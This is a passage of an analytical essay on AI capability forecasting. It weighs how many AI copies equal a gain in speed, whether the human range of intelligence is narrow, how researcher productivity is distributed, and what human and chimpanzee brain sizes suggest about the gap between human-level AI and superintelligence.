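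These results are a reason to value speed above copies. An AI that works 200 times as fast can finish a long chain of dependent steps in a two-hundredth of the time, while 200 copies may be no quicker than one. Speed doesn't necessarily make up for lower quality, though, because a weaker model may make a mistake somewhere along the chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that majority voting among copies of a smaller model slightly improved its performance on long tasks but didn't make it as reliable as a larger one.

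Other problems depend on a single insight. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the key idea, 3,000 copies will find it about 95% of the time. But if the chance is one in a trillion, even 20 million copies have only a 0.002% chance. The true odds are probably worse, because copies of the same model tend to share blind spots.

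Someone also has to recognise the right answer among all the attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined what happens when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Each further attempt is another chance for it to do so, and the best number of attempts was finite and low. Weaker models also had a larger gap between how often their answers passed the check and how often they were right. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem when a computer can check the proof, but there is no such checker for a proposed research direction.

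OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it is in practice to separate the effect of model quality from that of the number of copies. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once, half as many as in Greenblatt's starting point. They found the proof in 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost at "millions of dollars". But the agents also ran on a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Work on a related problem, the Euler equations, suggests that this higher quality contributed much to the result. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. A clean test would put 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra on the same problem.

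Economists often handle the limits of teamwork with a discount on numbers:

effective labour = speed × copies^*λ*

Doubling the copies is as good as doubling their speed if *λ* = 1, while extra copies add nothing if *λ* = 0. For AI research, Greenblatt has used 0.7 and later suggested about 0.55. A thousand times as many copies are equivalent to a 126-fold increase in speed at 0.7, or a 45-fold increase at 0.55. Together with the 4-fold gain in actual speed, the 6 OOMs increase effective labour by a factor of about 500 or 180, before counting any gain in quality. Both are far less than the 4,000-fold increase in the headcount.

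### When ability costs more to run

Some innovations raise ability but make each copy much more expensive to run, for example by having the model reason for longer before it answers. Greenblatt mostly sets this complication aside, though it could change the split considerably. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a company relying on such methods could run fewer copies of each new model, and that the first human-level AI would cost more.

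If the innovations behind each 1.2 SDs of ability also tripled the compute needed to run a copy, they would cancel the whole gain in copies. After 6 OOMs, the company in the worked example would have 20,000 copies rather than 20 million, though each would be just as able.

Running compute can also substitute for training compute, at least over a limited range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on a test of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while one trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) also finds that weaker models can match stronger ones only to some extent, and that doing so takes more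 compute.

But a company doesn't have to pay the higher cost for every step. Greenblatt notes that a slow, smart model paired with a fast, weaker one can come close to a system that is both fast and smart. The saving depends on how much of the work the weaker model can do, and on whether either model can identify which steps need the smarter one.

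## The argument that the human range is narrow

Long before Greenblatt compared language models with people, others tried to estimate the width of the human range without measuring any AI systems. They argued that the cleverest and dullest humans have almost the same brain, so developers who can build an AI as capable as the dullest human should soon be able to build one as capable as the cleverest, and then more capable ones.

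### The village idiot and Einstein

In the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale has the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. The other has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, and extends far beyond them. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky compares any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks", tiny beside the differences between either of them and a chimpanzee.

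The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky reserved the far right for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, but admitted that reasoning from such examples is generalising from fiction.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues more soberly that intelligence can exceed the human level. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics should allow thinking at least a million times faster. The brain's algorithms also seem improvable, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

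In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded from this picture that building a machine as smart as a village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote Bostrom's stages, in which a machine first matches the human baseline, then the combined intellect of humanity, and eventually far exceeds both.

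The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains share nearly one design.
2. Little engineering effort separates minds that share a design, so building Einstein is only slightly harder than building the village idiot.
3. The scale of possible minds extends far above Einstein.
4. Therefore, AI will cross the human range quickly and won't stop at the top.

The list of shared brain parts is poor support for the first premise. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published the 2008 essay, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning would place Einstein close to a mouse. A better reason to accept the premise is that in all humans these parts develop from nearly the same genes and in similar proportions. The second premise is more doubtful because it relies on an inference from the similarity between brains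 to the effort of building a machine.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who repeat the argument often treat three claims as one: that the human range is small relative to the range of ability below it, that AI will cross it fast, and that superintelligence is not far above it. Any of these could be true without the others.

Suppose it takes 30 OOMs of effective compute to get from the simplest program to the village idiot, and 2 more to reach Einstein. The human range is then only a sixteenth of the whole distance, but at the ordinary pace, AI would still take 20 months to cross it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex essay by Scott Alexander, describes a much faster crossing, in which AI matches an average person on January 1st and Einstein on January 2nd. If the range is 2 OOMs, this would require progress about 600 times faster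 than the ordinary pace. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, but his concession was not about how much room there is above them.

Even if intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, superintelligence isn't necessarily close. Getting there could still take an enormous amount of compute if each further gain in ability requires far more than the last. To conclude that superintelligence is close, the argument also needs the premise that the compute needed for further gains doesn't rise steeply just above the level of the best humans.

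Yudkowsky defends this premise by saying there is "no known reason" for the difficulty of building intelligence to rise sharply just past human level. The fossil record doesn't suggest that human ancestors needed ten times as long for each improvement in intelligence, and their brains grew only about fourfold over five million years, so the gains didn't depend on vast increases in brain size. This is reasonable evidence that improvements didn't get much harder on the way to human intelligence, but the premise is about improvements beyond it, for which there is no evolutionary record.

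One possible reason for a steeper path is that humans owe much of their success to advances that can't happen twice. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but people are also far more numerous and use language to build on each other's discoveries. If the big gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, AI can't repeat it. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1% of the way to accumulating knowledge fully, since AIs could copy complete skills to one another. But he also grants that going from no accumulation to 1% might be worth more than going from 1% to 99%.

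This objection matters less for comparisons between people. The median researcher and the best one both have language, writing and a library, so one-time gains of this kind can't explain the difference between them. The objection is more of a problem for forecasts that use the gap between chimps and humans to predict the gap between humans and superintelligence.

### When a narrow range does bring superintelligence near

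Under the AI Futures Project's rule of twice the gap, the distance to ASI depends on the width of the human range. Let *R* be the gap between the median professional and the best, measured in OOMs of effective compute. If each SD of ability takes the same number of OOMs above the best human as below, then ASI is 2*R* above the best human. That distance is 2 OOMs if *R* is 1 OOM, and 8 OOMs if *R* is 4.

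In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, the forum writer tickybob (2025) makes a toy estimate that shows how small *R* might be. It treats all differences in human intelligence as if they came from differences in neuron count. The best of 10 billion people, about 6.5 SDs above the median, would then have about 6 times the median person's "effective" neurons. A language model with 6 times the parameters needs roughly 36 times the training compute, or about 1.5 OOMs. Doubling this puts ASI about 3 OOMs above the best human, a gap that would take two and a half years to close at the ordinary pace. Tickybob likewise concludes that the step from human-level AI to ASI would take at most a few years on current trends.

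This is about 4.2 SDs per OOM, three and a half times Greenblatt's figure. It relies on the assumption that AI would scale the same way as a brain, which tickybob thinks is probably wrong.

Even if the estimate of *R* is right, the gap between the best human and ASI depends on how the pattern continues. In tickybob's model, each SD *adds* the same number of neurons, about 76% of the median person's total. ASI, at three times the best human's 6.5 SDs, would have about 16 times the median number. That takes 7 times as much compute as matching the best human, so the gap is 0.85 OOMs instead of 3. But the additive model fails at the low end, because it gives a negative number of effective neurons to anyone more than 1.3 SDs below the median, or about 9% of people. If each SD instead *multiplies* the number of neurons by the same factor, nobody has a negative number, and the gap is 3 OOMs again.

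IQ scores can't show which version is right. A commenter on the post noted that test publishers rescale the raw results to have a fixed average and spread. The bell curve is partly a product of this scoring method, so it isn't good evidence that the brain's advantages add up rather than multiply.

Even if the human range is narrow and superintelligence by the AI Futures Project's standard is close, superintelligence by Chalmers's standard could be very far away. Chalmers's standard uses the distance from mouse to human, which in Yudkowsky's picture is large compared with the differences between people.

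### Similar designs and broken machines

Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the second premise, that little effort separates minds with a shared design, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars of the same design. Some can drive at a few hundred miles per hour, while others barely crawl. A hobbyist is building a car that is not quite as fast as the slowest of them. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the hobbyist expects the home-made car to be going very fast soon after it reaches 2 miles per hour.

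This reasoning is mistaken because a slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. Someone could fix it in an afternoon, since the car already contains nearly all the design work that goes into a fast one. The home-made car doesn't, so closing the same gap in speed might take two centuries of engineering. In the same way, a genius may have a better copy of the common human design than other people do, rather than a better design. Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI became more capable than dead people years ago, but that didn't mean it was about to surpass living ones.

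Evolution gives us reason to expect many imperfect copies. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. The balance between the two depends on the mutation rate, how strongly selection favours intelligence, and how much damage a typical mutation does, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would therefore vary in intelligence whether the next improvement to the brain were easy or nearly impossible, so we can infer little from this variation about which it is.

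Grace allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation closely tracked the difficulty of designing a small improvement. Other causes of variation could be informative too. In an example from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, finding that people become much smarter when their brains spend more energy on thinking would suggest that scaling up an AI brings large gains. Evidence about brain size is useful because it also concerns a specific cause of differences in ability.

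AI Impacts also disputes that the human range is narrow in performance. On most tasks, people range from world champions down to those who can't do the task at all. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies are nearly identical in design. In several board games, AI has taken decades to go from amateur to champion level.

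But a wide range of scores doesn't necessarily mean a wide range in compute. The difference between 0 and 100 on a mathematics contest could correspond to half an OOM of compute or to five. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from general ability rather than from learning or non-cognitive skills. A difference in how much two people have practiced may be a poor guide to what separates two AI designs.

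Another reply is that mutations explain why people differ but not why the differences should be large compared with those between species. In the 2021 podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan says it would be very surprising to find a species of fish that was better at maths than one person and worse than another. Grace answers that animals can't do such tasks at all, so humans cover most of the range above zero. Filan isn't fully persuaded, because some apes and parrots have a little language, and practically every adult human seems to use language better than they do.

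Animals that score zero on a test are weak evidence for either side. If a fish and a chimpanzee both fail every question on a maths test, the test can't measure how far either is below the worst human. The few animals with some language are better evidence, and they suggest that ordinary adults are closer to each other than to other species in at least one ability.

The analogy also depends on what AI is like when it reaches the human range. Grace's hobbyist has a primitive car, but an AI could resemble the broken rocket car if it already had most of what it needed and a few fixable faults held it back. It might then cross the human range as fast as Yudkowsky expected. Comparing human brains can't show which of the two cars AI will resemble.

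If the broken-machine picture is right, human variation is a poor guide to how far intelligence can extend above the best humans, a question AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside. Suppose the average person carries 100 mutations that each reduce intelligence by the same small amount, and that the number varies by chance with an SD of 10. Someone 5 SDs above the median then carries about 50, and someone with none is 10 SDs above. Getting up to 10 SDs therefore only requires removing faults from an existing design. Reaching the AI Futures Project's bar of 15 SDs would require a better design, and people who differ only in their number of faults provide no evidence about how hard one is to find. If the average were 400 mutations, with an SD of 20, a faultless person would be 20 SDs above the median, well past the bar.

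### Could the human range be vast?

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until seeing Grace's evidence that AI often takes decades to get from mediocre to brilliant. In a Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander tries to reconcile the two. The essay first considers Grace's explanation, harmful mutations, but this leaves the puzzle that also troubles Filan: the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein.

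Another possibility is that people do some tasks with hardware that evolved for something else. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it does only a couple of operations per second. Suppose most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while the best players use much more of the brain's power. Even a weak program could then match most people, and the range of human skill at chess would be wide even though the brains were nearly identical.

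Alexander's counterexample was driving, which uses abilities people evolved to have, like recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. Image recognition fits the theory better, because AI crossed the human range in about three years, compared with about 30 for chess, according to figures Filan cites from AI Impacts. But Grace cautions that the image recognition figure is vague, partly because human scores depend on how bored people get looking at the pictures.

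Unevenness could also explain the slow crossings of the human range. An AI might be far above humans at some parts of a task and far below at others, and average out to roughly human level for years. Alexander finds it surprising that the average lands inside the human range so often. One commenter has a good explanation, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning, and so not for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

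The last possibility is that the human range really is vast. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, Einstein is further above the average person than the average person is above a mouse. An AI project that took five years to reach chimp level and continued at the same rate would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level. Under the rule of twice the gap, superintelligence would start at 400, which would take another 50 years to reach.

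Alexander sees a darker implication in the same numbers. Evolution got from something like a chimp to humans quickly, so if the difference in ability is vast, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. The human range could then be enormous in ability and still small in effective compute, the measure that matters for the gap. Alexander notes that AI hadn't worked like this up to then, since better chess programs and self-driving cars took a lot of work. The essay ends with Alexander unsure whether the idea is right.

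### Many abilities, no single scale

Yudkowsky's line and Alexander's Zoological IQ both place every mind on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such scale exists, except as an arbitrary construction. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One reasonable set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another equally reasonable set might give a very different number.

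Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. A high IQ score goes along with other abilities in humans, but the same score from an AI may not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI and human brains have different architectures. They consider a system with very uneven strengths much more likely than one that beats humans at virtually everything.

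If they are right, AI passes the village idiot and Einstein at different times in different skills, so crossing the human range can take a long time even if the range is narrow. Suppose AI takes two years to get from the median professional to the best in every field, but reaches the median in the last field ten years after the first. The whole process then takes twelve years, although each field takes only two.

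Forecasters can reasonably reply that they don't need one scale for all possible minds, because they can choose the tasks they care about and measure AI on each one. The AI Futures Project's bar applies job by job, so an AI can't make up for failing at law by being brilliant at chemistry. The choice of tasks is centred on humans, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to, but it suits a forecast of when AI will surpass people at their own work.

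How much information a single score loses is also partly an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say it loses a great deal to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. If models that improve on one benchmark usually improve on others, a combined score like the one Ho and colleagues built can track progress well, but it would be much less useful for finding the lagging skills that delay superintelligence.

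## How far the best experts stand above typical ones

The rule of twice the gap places superintelligence a certain number of SDs above the best human, but a takeoff model also needs to know how much more an AI at that height could achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates this by comparing the best researchers with typical ones and extending the pattern upwards. It assumes that each further SD multiplies a researcher's output by the same factor:

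output at *z* SDs = median output × *k*^(*z* / *z*_top)

Here *k* is the best researcher's output divided by the median researcher's, and *z*_top is the number of SDs between them, about 3.1 in a company of 1,000. At 9.3 SDs, the height of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), output is *k*³ times the median. The evidence offers values of *k* from about 3 to 10, and cubing them spreads them much further apart:

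| *k* | Gain per SD | SIAR relative to the best human | SIAR relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 1.46× | 11× | 34× |
| 3.7 | 1.53× | 14× | 51× |
| 6.25 | 1.81× | 39× | 244× |
| 10 | 2.10× | 100× | 1,000× |

### Counting papers and programs

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley counted how many papers the staff of large laboratories published. At Los Alamos, 161 people produced 258 papers over four years. More than a third published nothing, and a small minority wrote most of the papers. AI Impacts cites Shockley's finding that a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones, who were the most numerous.

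Shockley's explanation was that a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, lists eight, including finding a good problem, making progress on it, knowing when to stop and writing adequately. A scientist's output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each. Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the hurdles, and equal at the rest, will publish eight times as much. When many independent factors multiply, output follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so each SD multiplies output by the same factor.

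However, the probability of clearing a hurdle cannot exceed 1. Suppose the median scientist clears each of the eight hurdles with probability 0.7 and the best scientist with probability 0.9. The best would then publish 7.5 times as much as the median, but a scientist who always cleared all eight would publish only 2.3 times as much as the best.

Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, fitted Shockley's data with a curve that has such a ceiling. The curve treats productivity as the product of three factors, each equally likely to take any value from zero to a maximum, so nobody can exceed 2³ = 8 times the average. It matches the Los Alamos counts closely, and Zener reports that it also fits Shockley's data where they depart from a lognormal.

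On Zener's curve, the best of 161 people typically produces about 10.5 times as much as the median, and an AI that was perfect in all three factors would produce less than 40% more than that person. On a lognormal curve with the same gap between the best person and the median, an AI twice as far above the best person as that person is above the median would produce 110 times as much as the best person. Zener assumed the ceiling, and it limits how many papers a person can write in four years, not the value of research. But the example shows that people can differ widely even when there is very little room above the best of them.

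Programmers are the other standard example. AI Impacts reports that they are commonly claimed to differ tenfold in productivity, but that this is disputed. Even if the claim is right, its meaning depends on which programmers are being compared. If the best programmer is ten times as productive as the worst, and the median is midway between them on a logarithmic scale, then the best is only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as productive as the median. On that scale, an AI that exceeded the best programmer by twice the gap between median and best would be 10 times as productive as the best. It would be 100 times as productive if the best programmer were ten times as productive as the median.

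### Asking researchers at AI companies

Papers from the 1950s are a distant proxy for AI research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the company's best rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25 times; Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 beforehand. For experiment selection alone, the median answer was 3.25 times.

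Kokotajlo and Lifland use the lower figure for progress beyond the best human, because an AI that has already mastered coding may be limited mainly by its choice of experiments. The step from the best human to SIAR equals two 3.25-fold jumps, or about a tenfold gain.

Eight friends are a small, unrepresentative sample, and they were guessing about a company none of them had seen. They were also estimating the speed of the whole company rather than the quality of one researcher. If the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, its best researcher could be more than 6.25 times as good as the median one without making the company 6.25 times as fast.

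The December 2025 model uses a narrower quantity, research taste, which is the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the model, research taste is lognormally distributed, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, warns that only some of its inputs have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

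The results of a second survey, with 12 respondents, are consistent with equal steps. If the steps are equal, taste should grow as much per SD from the 90th percentile to the top as it does from the median to the top. In the comments on the post, Lifland gave the ratio of these two growth rates as 1.01 for a company with 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one with 100.

The second figure is odd, though, because a smaller assumed company size shortens the range above the 90th percentile proportionally more than it shortens the whole range. The same answers should therefore give a *higher* ratio, about 1.3. Lifland's one-line description may leave out part of the calculation. In any case, the survey covers only people up to the top of the company, and nobody can survey researchers at 9 SDs.

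### Fifty times the median

If 3.1 SDs multiply taste by 3.7, then by extrapolation 9.3 SDs multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. A SIAR would then learn as much from 10 experiments as the median researcher learns from 500.

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa questioned this step in the same discussion and had "no idea" whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. Lifland replied that the model also includes limits on taste, which Kwa's summary had left out. In the model, taste therefore grows more slowly than the formula implies, and the exponential is a good approximation only around the human range. This makes the model more reasonable, but its estimate at 9 SDs depends on where the forecasters set the limit, which can't be determined from the surveys of human researchers.

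Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. A perfect researcher would get insights from all ten, only five times as many as the very good one. The rest of a 50-fold gain would have to come from bigger insights, or from learning the same thing with a smaller experiment. Both seem possible, since a clever test on a small model can sometimes replace a large one. But these skills are different from choosing which experiments to run, and there is no particular reason to expect gains from them to continue the same curve.

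### The shape of the distribution

If output is lognormally distributed, each SD multiplies it by the same factor. If it were normally distributed, each SD would add the same amount. If it followed a power law, in which the share of people above a given output falls by a fixed factor every time that output doubles, each SD would multiply output by more than the last.

Suppose that under all three, the researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times as good as the median. The results at 9.3 SDs are then:

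| Distribution | 90th percentile relative to the median | 9.3 SDs relative to the median | 9.3 SDs relative to the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1× | 9× | 2.5× |
| Lognormal | 1.7× | 51× | 14× |
| Power law | 1.4× | 15,000× | 4,000× |

SIAR could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 4,000 times as good as the best human, depending on whether a researcher at the 90th percentile is 2.1, 1.7 or 1.4 times as good as the median. The survey of 12 people best fits the middle row (1.7), so the evidence for the lognormal among AI researchers depends on those 12 people being able to tell 1.7 from 1.4.

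Studies of other occupations have much larger samples, but they disagree about how performance is distributed. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance follows a power law rather than a normal distribution. *Productivity of a Scientist* describes a similar result from 1926, when Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in a chemistry index and found a power law with an exponent of about 2. With that exponent, the most prolific of 10,000 scientists would publish about ten times as much as the most prolific of 1,000. But Lotka had too little data to tell a power law from a lognormal, and a lognormal fits the publication records of more than 3 million authors between 1969 and 2004.

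*On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2013) disputes O'Boyle and Aguinis's conclusion because their measures may have produced the extreme skew. It proposes seven criteria that a measure should meet before anyone uses it to infer the distribution of performance. Skew produced by the measure seems like a serious problem for counts of rare successes. If a field gives one prize a year, nearly everyone has a score of zero, even if the candidates are almost equally good.

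Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation assumes a lognormal distribution, but elsewhere they call research taste "heavy-tailed" and speculate that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher. A lognormal with their own survey figure of 3.25 times gives much less. If 3 SDs separate an AI company's median researcher from its best, as Greenblatt guesses, that figure works out to 1.48 times per SD. In a field of 2 million people, the best person on a million Earths is only about 2.2 SDs above the best on one, and so 2.4 times as good. A tenfold gain requires a heavier tail, which would make the step to SIAR far larger than tenfold.

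The 3.7 figure is also modest compared with the publication data. In the model's distribution, the top 1% of researchers have less than 3% of the company's total taste. *Productivity of a Scientist* cites a study of 15 million scientists in which fewer than 1% published every year, and that group accounted for 41.7% of all papers. Part of the difference is due to AI companies hiring from a narrow band of talent, and the rest may be because paper counts depend on much besides ability.

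### Output is not ability

Some people have long publication lists for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. In some fields, laboratory technicians are listed as authors on hundreds of papers. Early success can also attract the money and collaborators that make later success easier. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, by Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, treats it as an open question whether heavy-tailed success in general reflects runaway dominance or the accumulation of skill. Its cases include Olympic medals and research grants to biologists and computer scientists.

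Luck widens the spread too. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) describes differences in performance as important but "often oversold", and focuses on how much people differ *predictably* rather than how much their results turn out to differ. The distinction matters a lot for an extrapolation, because an AI company that copied the scientist with the best record would copy that scientist's ability but not the luck. Suppose the scientist has ten times the median output, and that luck accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of output. Ability then accounts, on average, for a factor of only √10 ≈ 3.2.

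Pay is an even worse guide to differences in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason to think that researchers vary widely in taste. Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but explains that small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace them. A marginally better training method improves a product for nearly a billion users, so a researcher who is twice as good could earn far more than twice as much. A competitor may also pay top researchers for their knowledge of expensive experiments it hasn't run. Pay can also understate differences in output. Shockley found in the 1950s that the best-paid laboratory staff earned at most about twice as much as their peers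 despite publishing many times more.

Seniority also matters, because senior researchers decide what other people work on. The December model takes the average taste of a company's researchers, so the top 0.3% contribute only about 1% of the total. Kwa thought their real contribution was larger because they can set research directions, and Lifland said the team had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time. Changing it could make a big difference. In the model's distribution, the average researcher has only 1.09 times the taste of the median one, so a company would lose little by replacing its whole staff with median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier forecast assumed that today's mix of staff already captures half of the gain, measured in logarithms, from moving from all-median to all-best researchers. For experiment selection, this makes today's mix √3.25 = 1.8 times as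 good as an all-median staff.

The question in their first survey is about replacing *everyone* in the company, so nobody gets credit for having a better job or more chips than a colleague. This wording avoids some of these problems, but it can't avoid the effect of hiring.

Selective hiring cuts off the lower part of the distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed a sign of this in salaries, where the lowest-paid researcher is much closer to the median than the highest-paid is. They didn't have time to include this effect in the forecast.

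The omission affects how much each SD multiplies taste. If the taste of the company's 1,000 researchers follows a bell curve, the best is 3.1 SDs above the median, and the 3.7-fold difference between them works out to 1.53 times per SD. But if the company hires only people more than 2 SDs above the wider field's median, its best researcher is 1.8 of the field's SDs above its median one, and each SD multiplies taste by 2.1. For an AI 10 SDs above the best human in the field, roughly where the AI Futures Project puts ASI, the first figure gives about 70 times the best human's taste and the second about 1,400 times.

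Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (2026) tests taste directly, which is better than relying on any of these proxies. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers choose the answer counted as correct about 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, does so 60% of the time. The answers come from other researchers' judgments, and those researchers' agreement was close to chance until they discussed their differences and Anthropic kept only the confident verdicts. So the benchmark can show whether an AI has reached the level of experienced researchers, but not how far it has surpassed them. Measuring that would require running the proposed experiments and comparing the results.

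## Brain size in primates and in humans

Surveys and publication counts show how much more the best people achieve than typical ones, but not how much extra compute would produce the difference. Researchers can estimate this roughly from brains, because they can measure both the hardware and the ability. They can compare humans with chimpanzees, or people with larger and smaller brains. The two comparisons need separate treatment because species differ in much more than brain size, while people's brains share nearly the same design and differ only slightly in size.

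### Three times a chimpanzee's brain

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. Weight is a poor guide to computing power across distant species, since a cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) instead compares numbers of neurons, which she counts by breaking brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. A capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52 g brain, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has only 1.6 billion in a 75 g brain. To hold ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain must be 35 times as large, but a primate brain only 11 times as large. Brain size is therefore a fair stand-in for neuron count when comparing primates with each other.

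The masses and whole-brain neuron counts below come from Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). The estimate for the chimpanzee's cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, comes from *The elephant brain in numbers*.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 400 g | 1,500 g | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion | 86 billion | 3.1 | 0.49 |
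| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 8 billion | 16 billion | 2.0 | 0.30 |

Scans of living brains agree with the first row. *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size* (Xiang, Crow and Roberts, 2019) compared scans of 91 people and 78 chimpanzees and found that human brains were 1.57 times as long, 1.57 times as high and 1.54 times as wide as chimpanzee brains. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.8 times the volume.

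The neuron counts are less certain. The chimpanzee counts are predictions from the primate scaling rule, and the human total comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, according to Live Science's *Human Brain Loses Billions of Neurons in New Analysis*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questions whether anyone knows the human number, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends it. The dispute hardly affects the ratio to chimpanzees, which would rise by less than 0.1 OOMs if the true human figure were the 100 billion that textbooks used to give.

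Human brains are about half an OOM larger than chimpanzee brains. The equivalent difference in training compute might be about 1 OOM, since model size grows with roughly the square root of training compute. If another step of the same size would put AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees, the gap to superintelligence would be 0.5 to 1 OOM, or less than a year of progress at the ordinary pace.

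One reason to doubt this is that an earlier tripling had much less effect. Herculano-Houzel notes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas, but only the second tripling led to technology. She suggests that ability may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it may jump once a brain passes a critical point. If she is right, the next tripling could have even more effect than the last. But the same facts would also fit if the second tripling came with another change that mattered more than size.

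Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in more than size. Xiang and colleagues found a twist in human brains, but not in chimpanzee brains, in which the right side protrudes at the front and the left side at the back. Among humans, the strength of the twist didn't depend on brain size. The researchers think it may be connected with language. Herculano-Houzel's counts show that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. But because some of the layout also changed, comparing humans with chimpanzees isn't a clean test of the effect of size alone.

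### What evolution was selecting for

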